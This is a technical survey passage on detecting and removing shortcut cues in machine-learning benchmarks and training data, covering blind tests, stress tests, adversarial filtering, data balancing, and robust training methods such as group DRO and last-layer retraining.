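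The most basic limitation is that a pair controls only for the confounds its author thought of. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can show that a model doesn't follow the intended rule but can't confirm that it does. A model might choose correctly between "couch" and "lamp" because it associates couches with vans, regardless of whether anyone could carry the object. Similarly, a model that had learned "wash the car, so drive" from the viral question would pass the pair with the gift card. To detect that shortcut, a tester could keep the goal of washing the car but say that the car is already parked at the car wash.

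## Finding and removing exploitable questions in a test set

A matched pair tests for a cue that someone already suspects. The designer of a test with thousands of questions also needs to find cues that nobody suspects, and then decide which questions to change or drop. For tests about images, the usual first step is a blind test, a partial-input baseline in which a model gets the question and answer options without the picture.

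### What blind tests find

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports tests of models on six benchmarks with the images withheld. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU this way, compared with 22.1% for random choice. Questions that at least six of eight language models could answer without the images made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D, two tests of school science. Some questions contain their own answers ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"), and others need only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?").

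The paper also compares image models with the language models inside them. Without images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 17.9 points higher on MMMU than Mixtral, the language model it uses. The paper takes such gaps as a sign that test questions had leaked into the image training. But Mixtral's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when the prompt included two examples, which reduce refusals and show the answer format. About half of the gap may therefore not be due to leaked questions.

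A blind test measures what a model can already answer, but not how many more questions it could answer after learning the test's patterns.

### Training a model on the test itself

Brown and colleagues measure this with a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Remove the images and divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
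3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any of this training.

On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. On a numerical question, it depends on how close the model's answer is. Suppose the untrained model gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 and the trained model gives it 0.70. The gain of 0.45 comes from patterns in the other folds, so the question is open to a statistical shortcut. If both models give it 0.70, the untrained model could already answer the question, which suggests a knowledge-based shortcut.

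The table shows average scores for Qwen2-7B, the language model they trained. CV-Bench tests spatial understanding of single images, VideoMME covers many kinds of video, and MMStar is the 2024 study's set of 1,500 questions, chosen because they seemed to need the image. The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Test | Qwen2-7B untrained | Qwen2-7B trained | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
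|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two tests with large gains from training, use question templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. Training added nothing on MMMU, where GPT-4o's blind success suggests prior knowledge. MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally safe from the untrained model's blind scores of 24.2 and 25.5, but training raised the score more than twice as much on VSI-Bench.

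Small gains mean little, because the results depend on details of the procedure. Counting correct first choices instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points on MMMU, the same as on MMStar. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs and different divisions into folds. The gain on VSI-Bench is steadier, and fell only to 17.0 points when all questions about a scene were kept in the same fold so that the model couldn't learn about the scene from its other questions.

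The subtraction also doesn't separate the two kinds of shortcut perfectly. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest on VSI-Bench's questions about object size, and it scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for a baseline that uses common answers. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object in the other folds. This works well for dishwashers, whose longest side averages 90 cm and varies by only about 3 cm. A model could learn that figure from training on the other folds or know it from pretraining, and the figure counts towards the gain only if the model couldn't produce it before that training.

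A model can learn these patterns without access to the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of what it had learned evidently didn't depend on seeing the videos.

### Measuring what a question gives away in bits

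Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, propose a measure that makes tests with different numbers of answers easier to compare. They train two copies of a model. One learns from inputs and labels, while the other gets labels with empty inputs, so it can learn only how common each label is. For a new question with input x and correct answer y, the usable information is

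log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | empty input).

In SNLI, the three labels are about equally common, so the second copy gives each a probability of about 1/3. If the first copy sees only the hypothesis, some possible results are:

| Probability of the correct label, given the hypothesis | Usable information |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.43 bits |
| 0.33 | 0 bits |
| 0.10 | −1.74 bits |

The maximum is 1.58 bits, so the hypothesis in the first row is almost enough on its own to predict the answer. The hypothesis in the last row is misleading, and the model would predict better without it.

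For BERT, complete SNLI pairs contained about 1.19 bits of usable information on average, hypotheses alone contained 0.57, and premises alone contained almost none. Nearly half of the usable information was therefore available without the premise. Shuffling the words in both sentences still left 1.11 bits, so BERT needed little grammar to do well.

The amount of usable information in a text depends on the model. Encrypting a text removes none of its information, but a model that can't decrypt the text can no longer use any of it.

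Usable information and the stress test use different baselines, so they can disagree. If 80% of a test's answers are "yes", the copy with empty inputs learns this too, so the imbalance adds no usable information, but it would raise the stress-test score. Facts from pretraining count as usable information, but the stress test subtracts whatever the untrained model could already answer.

A question can have little usable information because its label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the sentences with the least usable information in CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and judged some to be mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which the data set lists as ungrammatical. A designer who keeps only the questions whose answers are hardest to predict will tend to keep such errors.

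### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering uses these measurements to build tests, by removing or replacing the questions that a trained model can predict. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *SWAG*, a test in which a model chooses the real ending of a video caption from four options. For each caption, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings. In each round, the researchers trained classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. If the classifiers easily rejected a wrong ending in the rest of the data, the researchers replaced it with a harder one. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

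BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also in random order. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The classifiers used to filter SWAG relied only on simple features of style, and the writing of the language model that produced the wrong endings was too distinctive for any filter to hide. When the researchers filtered that model's endings with BERT instead, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from OpenAI's newer GPT, it fell below 30%.

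HellaSwag was built with the stronger text generator and the stronger filter. BERT scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%. *HellaSwag* (2019) concluded that tests must change as models improve, but the test itself stayed in use for years. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that it still appears in the technical reports of models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. The paper also argues that nonsensical text and answers that don't depend on the context undermine tests of common sense.

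SWAG and HellaSwag needed a large supply of machine-written answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a method called AFLite that removes existing questions instead. The workers who wrote WinoGrande's questions did so in twins, following an older test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. One pair in the older test is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small", and the task is to say what "it" refers to. WinoGrande has a blank instead of the pronoun, and the task is to choose which of two names or objects fills it. In each round, the researchers trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions, using numerical summaries of the text from RoBERTa. They then gave each question a predictability score:

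correct predictions by classifiers that did not train on it / all predictions by those classifiers.

In each round, they removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, as long as each scored at least 0.75. This left 12,282 of about 47,000 questions. Many of the removed questions paired a negative description of a person with a negative word at the end. Counting words would have missed this pattern of tone.

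AFLite often removed only one question from a matched pair, leaving about a third of the remaining questions without their partners. It also seems to have removed useful training material. On the filtered test, RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 training questions that remained after filtering, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the full collection.

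### How the choice of filter changes a test

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, using three models to summarise the text. One of them, ESIM, is older and weaker than the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version of SNLI | Training pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
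| Original | 550,000 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random subset | 92,000 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| Filtered with ESIM | 138,000 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT | 109,000 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The random subset is an important control because a smaller training set would lower accuracy whatever it contained. Randomly removing five-sixths of the data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 4.3 points, while filtering to the same size lowered it by 30. But filtering also lowered human accuracy by about 10 points, so the filter had removed some easy, legitimate questions and kept a larger share of ambiguous ones.

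The filter also affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa outscored BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, by 9.6 on the version filtered with BERT, and by 5.6 on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Filtering with one model makes the test especially hard for that model and related models, which may explain part of another model's lead.

Removing questions in small batches is safer than removing them all at once. Suppose the longer of two options is correct in 700 of 1,000 questions. Removing all 700 would leave 300 questions in which the shorter option is always correct, so length would predict every answer. Removing only 400 of them would leave 300 of each kind, and length would no longer predict the answer. A designer who retrains the classifiers after every batch can stop near that point. The repeated rounds also found more exploitable questions, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% on SNLI after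 a single round of filtering with a single model, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

There is some evidence that filtering training data makes models rely less on shortcuts. On the HANS examples where the subsequence rule fails, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random third, and 46.3% after training on a filtered third.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

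Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite into Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a batch of the questions with the highest stress-test scores, reruns the stress test on the rest, and repeats. They also wrote filters by hand for each type of question in VSI-Bench, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. These filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%) to produce VSI-Bench-Debiased.

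On this smaller test, the version of LLaVA-Video-7B trained on the 10,000 template questions scored 32.0 blind, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with the videos, down from 57.1. The drop in the blind score alone proves little, since the filters were designed to remove questions that are easy to answer blind. It is more informative to compare the gap between the two scores with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random.

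| Version of VSI-Bench | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 |
| 54% removed at random | 12.4 |
| 54% removed by automatic pruning | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% removed by hand-written filters | 16.7 |

The random figure is an average over ten attempts with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance can't explain the gap of 16.7. The filters still removed many questions that the video helped to answer. Multiplying the gap by the number of questions puts the video's total benefit at about 636 points on the original test and 394 on the pruned one, so VSI-Bench-Debiased keeps 62% of the benefit with 46% of the questions.

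The change in the gap also varied among the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested, from −0.5 to +6.8 points, and it was large only for the two with the highest blind scores on the original test. This makes sense if those two had learned VSI-Bench's patterns and the others mostly had not.

Pruning did not eliminate the patterns. Training on the template questions still raised the score on the pruned test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by 11.7 points without the videos and 17.4 points with them. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the pruned version, so pruning may have created new cues that went undetected.

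On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove, automatically pruning 100 questions raised the gap for another model from 6.7 to 7.5. As a control, 1,000 random removals of the same size gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8. The small rise alone therefore does not show that the pruning worked, since removing questions at random can produce a larger one.

### The costs of pruning

Pruning changes what a test measures. The filters removed 86% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy ones rose from 4% to 9% of the whole test. Brown and colleagues therefore released VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement.

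The choice of questions to remove also depends heavily on the model used to find them, so a test has no single correct pruned version. When Brown and colleagues removed 200 questions with the language model and 1,000 with the random forest, only 68 were in both groups, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods ranked questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. But even when the only change was replacing Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B, about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions changed.

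A designer who finds an exploitable question can remove it, rewrite it, accept the bias, or collect more varied examples. For the questions about size, more varied examples would mean fewer dishwashers and more objects whose sizes vary widely, such as ceiling lights.

### Blind filters in current use

Many designers still use the simpler blind test as a filter. MMStar (2024) excludes any question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly without the image. Its final questions were then chosen by hand. For *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran four language models ten times on each MMMU question and dropped the question if at least three of the models were right in more than half of their runs.

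Raising the number of options from four to as many as ten lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses account for about half of this drop. Random guessing scores 24.9% before the change and 12.8% after it, so a model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would drop from about 65% to 59%. The other half may come from wrong options that are harder to rule out.

Newer tests use similar filters with different rules. *DataVista* (2026), a test about videos that present data, drops a question if Gemini 3 Flash answers it correctly in one blind attempt. *CaptionQA* (2025) uses ten attempts with the options in random order and drops questions on which the model does slightly better than chance.

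These rules differ in how many good questions they discard by accident. Suppose a question has four options and can't be answered without the image, and each model guesses an option and repeats it on every attempt. DataVista's rule would remove 25% of such questions, MMStar's 32% and MMMU-Pro's 5%. These figures are rough because they assume that models guess independently, which isn't quite true.

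*MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for long conversations with images, uses a language model to judge whether the text alone is enough to answer each question. According to the paper, this guarantees that a strong text-only model can't solve the test. But the judge is instructed to pass a question unless the text explicitly contains the answer, even when an educated guess is possible. A set of counting questions whose answer is usually "2" could therefore pass this filter.

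None of these filters trains a model on the test's own questions, so they can all miss the kind of pattern the stress test found in VSI-Bench.

### Generating questions that rule out listed cues

A designer who generates questions by program can also prevent known shortcuts from working in the first place. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, did this to create models whose reasoning they knew, so that they could test methods for explaining models' decisions. Their pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" They listed four kinds of shortcut:

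- giving the most common answer
- counting all the red squares, wherever they are
- going by the most common kind of object in the picture
- using only some of the conditions when a question has several.

To defeat the last of these, the program places decoys. Let V_i be the positions that satisfy condition i. For each condition k, the program tries to put at least one object of the right kind in the region

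C_k = (positions that satisfy every condition except k) \ V_k,

where "\ V_k" means leaving out the positions that satisfy condition k. If the question is how many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle, one decoy is a red square to the left of the circle but below the triangle. Another is above the triangle but to the right of the circle. A model that ignores either condition counts too many.

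Belsare and colleagues also generated a second data set in which counting all the red squares always gives the right answer. That shortcut works for 36% of the questions with decoys. A model trained on the second data set scored 100% on it but 49% on the questions with decoys. It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve positions, so it had specifically failed to learn the spatial relations.

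The decoys work better for counting than for yes-or-no questions. If there is a red square to the left of the blue circle, extra red squares elsewhere can't make "yes" wrong. On sparse grids, the model that had learned the shortcut scored 8% to 36% on counting questions with spatial conditions, but 46% to 62% on the yes-or-no versions.

Some cues remain. In one group of counting questions with three conditions, always answering "1" would be right 37% of the time. The decoys also created a new pattern, because they often make the object asked about the most common one in the picture, as it was in 99% of the pictures in one group. This pattern doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but it shows why a designer should stress-test even questions generated to exclude every cue on a list.

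## Balancing the data, and the limits of balance

Filtering removes questions in which a cue gives away the answer. Balancing instead changes how often the cue appears with each answer, until the cue no longer helps predict the answer.

The simplest case is the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, point out that option B is correct in more than 60% of the questions in SpuriVerse, the test of misleading visual cues. On the original order, always answering B would have beaten the best system they tested, which scored 56.4%. They therefore shuffled the options once and gave every system the same shuffled questions.

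Shuffling the answer options barely changed the score of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, from 39.6% to 39.8%. But a version that the researchers had fine-tuned on 641 other questions fell from 50.2% to 40.2%. Almost all of its apparent improvement had depended on the order of the options, presumably because fine-tuning had made it more likely to choose option B.

Shuffling is cheap because an option's position has nothing to do with whether it is right. Balancing the content of questions takes more work.

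### A second photograph for each question

VQA is a large collection of questions about photographs. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains why balancing the answers across the whole collection would not have been enough. "Yes" is right for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". A collection could have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still let a model answer from the opening words. The designer has to balance P(answer | question) as well as P(answer), so that the answer is uncertain given only the question.

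They did this by looking for a second photograph for every question. Paid online workers saw the question, the original answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph, often because the alternative is rare, like a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the new answer was the same as the old one.

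The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a model given only the questions and of MCB, which was also given the photographs and had won a 2016 competition on VQA.

| | Old training data, old test | Old training data, balanced test | Balanced training data of the same size, balanced test | All the balanced training data, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
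| Question and photograph | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Difference | 12.2 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |

On the balanced test, seeing the photographs raised the score by 12.8 points for a model trained on the old data and by 14.6 points for one trained on the same amount of balanced data. Balanced training therefore made the model use the photographs more. But the wording of the questions still helped considerably, since models without the photographs scored well above the 24.0% achieved by always giving the most common answer. Another model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs after training on the old data, and still in 49.4% after balanced training.

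### A statistical test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that data for language tasks should meet the strictest standard of balance described earlier, p(y | x) = 1 / |Y|, under which no single word x makes any of the |Y| labels more likely than the others. They reason that context can reverse the effect of any word, so understanding means combining words. A model that predicts praise from "amazing" alone has learned how often reviewers use the word sincerely, rather than how to interpret it in context.

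Real data sets miss this standard because the people who write or choose the examples have habits. Gardner and colleagues represent a habit as selective rejection. Suppose the examples containing some word start out evenly divided between two labels, but the writer throws away those with one of the labels with probability r. The share of the remaining examples that have the other label is

0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r).

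If r is 0.4, the share is 62.5%.

An uneven share can also arise by chance, so they test each word with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n],

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p̂ is the observed share with a given label and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For a word with a share of 62.5% and two labels:

- with 100 examples, z = 0.125 / 0.05 = 2.5
- with 400 examples, z = 0.125 / 0.025 = 5.

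A value of 2.5 would be convincing for one word chosen in advance, but some of SNLI's 28,000 words would reach it by chance. Gardner and colleagues corrected for the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 4.96. The word therefore counts as an artefact with 400 examples but not with 100. With two labels, a word that appears in 100 examples passes the threshold if about 75% of them have the same label. For a word in 10,000 examples, about 52.5% is enough.

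This explains why larger data sets show more artefacts even if the writers' habits stay the same. Collecting more examples in the same way brings the observed share closer to 62.5%, not to 50%, and makes smaller departures from balance detectable. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI showed far fewer artefacts than the whole, although the same people had written it. Comparing the quality of two data sets by counting artefacts is therefore a mistake unless the comparison allows for their sizes. A high z also doesn't measure harm, because the word in the example lets a model guess correctly 62.5% of the time whether z is 2.5 or 5.

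Models seem to learn some of these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was among the 50 with the highest z for that label than when it was among the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

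They also advise people who balance data by editing it to change the label in about half of the edits. This advice comes from an analysis of the edited examples alone, and it changes if the originals stay in the data set. Suppose a word goes with praise 62.5% of the time, and each original is edited once with the word left in place. If every edit reverses the label, the word goes with praise 37.5% of the time in the edited examples and 50% of the time overall. If only half the edits reverse it, those figures are 50% and 56.25%. Reversing every label doesn't help with words that express the opinion, because the editor usually replaces those words too.

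### The argument that balance can't work

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing data sets at all. They argue that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, that too much leaves nothing to learn, and that models need some of the correlations.

They begin with a training set of four phrases.

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
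| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard in *Competency Problems*. But a model can fit the set by memorising the four pairs of words. It would then classify "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and would have no basis for classifying "good" alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing every spurious correlation requires balancing combinations of words too.

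The example shows that balancing single words isn't enough. The pair "very good" still belongs to the intended rule, because it expresses praise unless something else in the sentence reverses it. The training set is flawed because it lacks longer phrases that contradict the memorised pairs. A designer could add such phrases while keeping them rare enough that "very good" still indicates praise.

Schwartz and Stanovsky next consider XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the answer, but the pair determines it. To balance the pairs, they copy each example, add an extra symbol to the copy, and give it the opposite answer.

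| Original input | Answer | Added input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

The eight examples still follow a rule: apply XOR, then reverse the answer if there is a star. Balancing the pairs has only moved the information into combinations of three, so their claim that this would prevent any model from learning the function is not quite right.

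The general claim is correct, because if the longest text in a data set has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features also balances each complete text, which leaves nothing to learn. But such a data set would have to give the same text each label equally often, which no designer would want. Schwartz and Stanovsky think that filtering with ever stronger models leads toward such a data set. This could happen if the model used as a filter can solve the task properly, because it would then remove questions simply for being answerable. A designer can reduce this risk by using a filter that sees only part of each question or is too weak to follow the intended rule.

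They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough to learn from. The intended rule is a better guide to what to balance than the number of words in a combination. A designer can balance the features the rule doesn't use and leave the combinations it needs intact. The computation required is a more serious obstacle, as with SimpleLogic, when resampling had to balance several features at once.

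### Why defaults matter more in training than in testing

Finally, Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Writers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, which a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn. For example, readers take "the president of the United States" to mean the current president unless the conversation is about 2019 or a television drama. They also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless the story gives a reason why they aren't.

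Balanced tests are still useful. A test with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients doesn't erase anything a model has learned, and it shows whether the model can set a default aside when the story gives a reason to. But its score won't predict accuracy in everyday use, where the default is usually right. A tester who also cares about everyday accuracy should include questions that give no such reason, and report the two scores separately.

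The objection is stronger when it comes to training. Suppose that 90% of reviews containing "amazing" are favourable, and a model sees a fragment in which that word is the only clue. Guessing "favourable" would be right 90% of the time, while a model trained to ignore the word would be right only half the time. How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the word depends on what else it has learned. A language model learns most of its associations in pretraining, and training on a small balanced data set for one task may not erase them.

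Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can improve performance on new data, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want to discourage. Otherwise they prefer to add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, to let models abstain or ask for more information, and to use fewer task-specific training examples. They illustrate the need for abstention with a review that says only that the film was, to the reviewer's great surprise, different from what they had expected. RoBERTa rated it positive with 99.99% confidence. Their first suggestion is closer to balancing than they imply, because every "not amazing" added to the training data weakens the link between "amazing" and praise.

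### Giving rare combinations more weight

Developers can also keep the data set as it is and change how much each example counts in training. The usual approach sorts examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land. The simplest method draws examples from every group equally often, which has much the same effect as making the groups equal in size.

Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for the model with the smallest loss on its worst group:

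minimise, over models, the largest average loss of any group.

Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and compute the model's loss on that example.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, multiplying the gradient by q_g.

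If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Groups that the model performs badly on therefore get more weight until it improves on them.

Equal sampling lacks this feedback, which matters when some groups are harder than others. In MultiNLI, where negation is a cue for contradiction, ordinary training scored 66.4% on the worst combination of label and negation, and group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling scored only 64.8%, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the rest.

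Group DRO fails, however, if the model can memorise its training data. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, no group has a clearly higher loss for the method to prioritise. When a network learning to tell blond hair from dark fitted its training data perfectly, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented the perfect fit, group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

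Both methods need someone to label the cue in every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on data that repeats each of them many times. A model trained briefly tends to rely on the shortcut, so its mistakes include many of the exceptions to it. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the bird photographs but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes.

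### Retraining only the last layer

A less demanding method is based on the possibility that a network has learned the intended features but gives them too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on the birds, then tested them with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A network trained with backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on the grey ones.

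These networks had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, so they may have learned many features of birds from it. But the researchers found something similar without this earlier training, in images that stack a digit on a harder picture, like those Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a simple classifier could read the harder feature from the network's internal values with high accuracy. When the digit always matched and the harder picture was a vehicle, the classifier could not read the harder feature reliably. Ordinary training can therefore fail to learn a feature, as the account of gradient starvation predicts, but a network that seems not to use a feature has often learned it.

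Their remedy is to train a network normally on all the data, discard its last layer, which turns the features into a decision, and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. The table compares accuracy in percent on the worst group. The fourth task is to identify toxic comments in data where toxicity is correlated with mentions of particular religions, races or sexes. The validation set is a smaller, separate set that developers normally use to choose training settings.

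| Method | Examples that need cue labels | Birds | Hair colour | MultiNLI | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Equal sampling | Training and validation | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| New last layer | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

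Except on MultiNLI, retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO with far fewer cue labels. It also partly answers the worry about defaults, because the network first learns from all the data, with their natural correlations, and only the last layer is retrained on balanced data. But retraining lowers average accuracy when the natural mix persists. Weighted by how common each group was in training, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on the birds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the comments.

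The method can't always replace full training either. When Kirichenko and colleagues used it to make a network rely less on texture, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on images with altered textures had raised it to 81.4%.

All the successful methods in the table depend on someone having identified the cue. Just Train Twice doesn't use cue labels in training, but it needs them to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, its score on the worst group of birds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small number of labels can be enough. The method reached 86.9% with 119 labelled photographs, but only 76.0% with half as many. It could also backfire in a data set with many mislabelled examples, because the first model's correct answers on those examples will count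 as errors, and the second model will train on those examples repeatedly.

### What recent work finds for language models

The group methods above suit classifiers with a few fixed labels and a known cue. Groups are much harder to define for a model that answers open-ended questions, because every question may contain a different cue. Recent studies have instead changed the training examples or restricted what the model sees.

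The results for changed examples are mixed. For example, Vompa and Tammet's edited logic problems helped only the models that also trained on written steps. Ye and colleagues selected their 641 training questions partly by dropping those that a language model could reliably answer without the picture. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-VL on these questions still lowered its accuracy on the shuffled SpuriVerse from 37.5% to 34.8%. Reinforcement learning on them lowered it to 44.5%, from the 47.4% that the model had scored before training when it reasoned before answering. This is likely because dropping such questions removes cues in the text, while SpuriVerse tests cues in the picture.

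Ye and colleagues' system, VISTA, limits access to those cues. A language model without access to the picture sends simple questions to a vision model, such as how many cups there are, and works out the answer from the replies. VISTA instructs the vision model to refuse questions that need interpretation. With Qwen2.5-VL as the vision model, VISTA scored 46.3% before training and 53.8% after reinforcement learning on the same 641 questions. On a test of everyday scenes, it scored 76.4%, slightly below the 78.0% scored by the vision model trained on its own.

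The comparison doesn't show that separating the two jobs caused the whole improvement, because VISTA also has an additional language model and its training used a learning rate ten times as high. The refusals account for only a small part of its lead, since it still scored 51.4% without them.

### Which correlations to remove

The z-test and the group methods treat a correlation as a fact about the data, but whether to remove it depends on its cause. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with sentences such as "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi wasn't great". Suppose the reviewers prefer pizza, so that 75% of the sentences about pizza are favourable and 75% of those about sushi are not. The word "pizza" then predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change whether a sentence is favourable.

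Suppose instead that half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation. "Delicious" then appears as often in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise, and so does "wasn't", so neither word predicts the label on its own. Yet changing either word reverses the meaning of a sentence. Knowing whether a feature predicts the label is therefore not enough to tell whether it affects the label.

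Eisenstein recommends removing a correlation when the feature predicts the label but changing the feature would leave the label the same. The word "pizza" meets both conditions, while "amazing" does not. These conditions are also a reasonable guide to which correlations will fail on new data, since it is much easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than one that uses "amazing" as an ordinary word of complaint.

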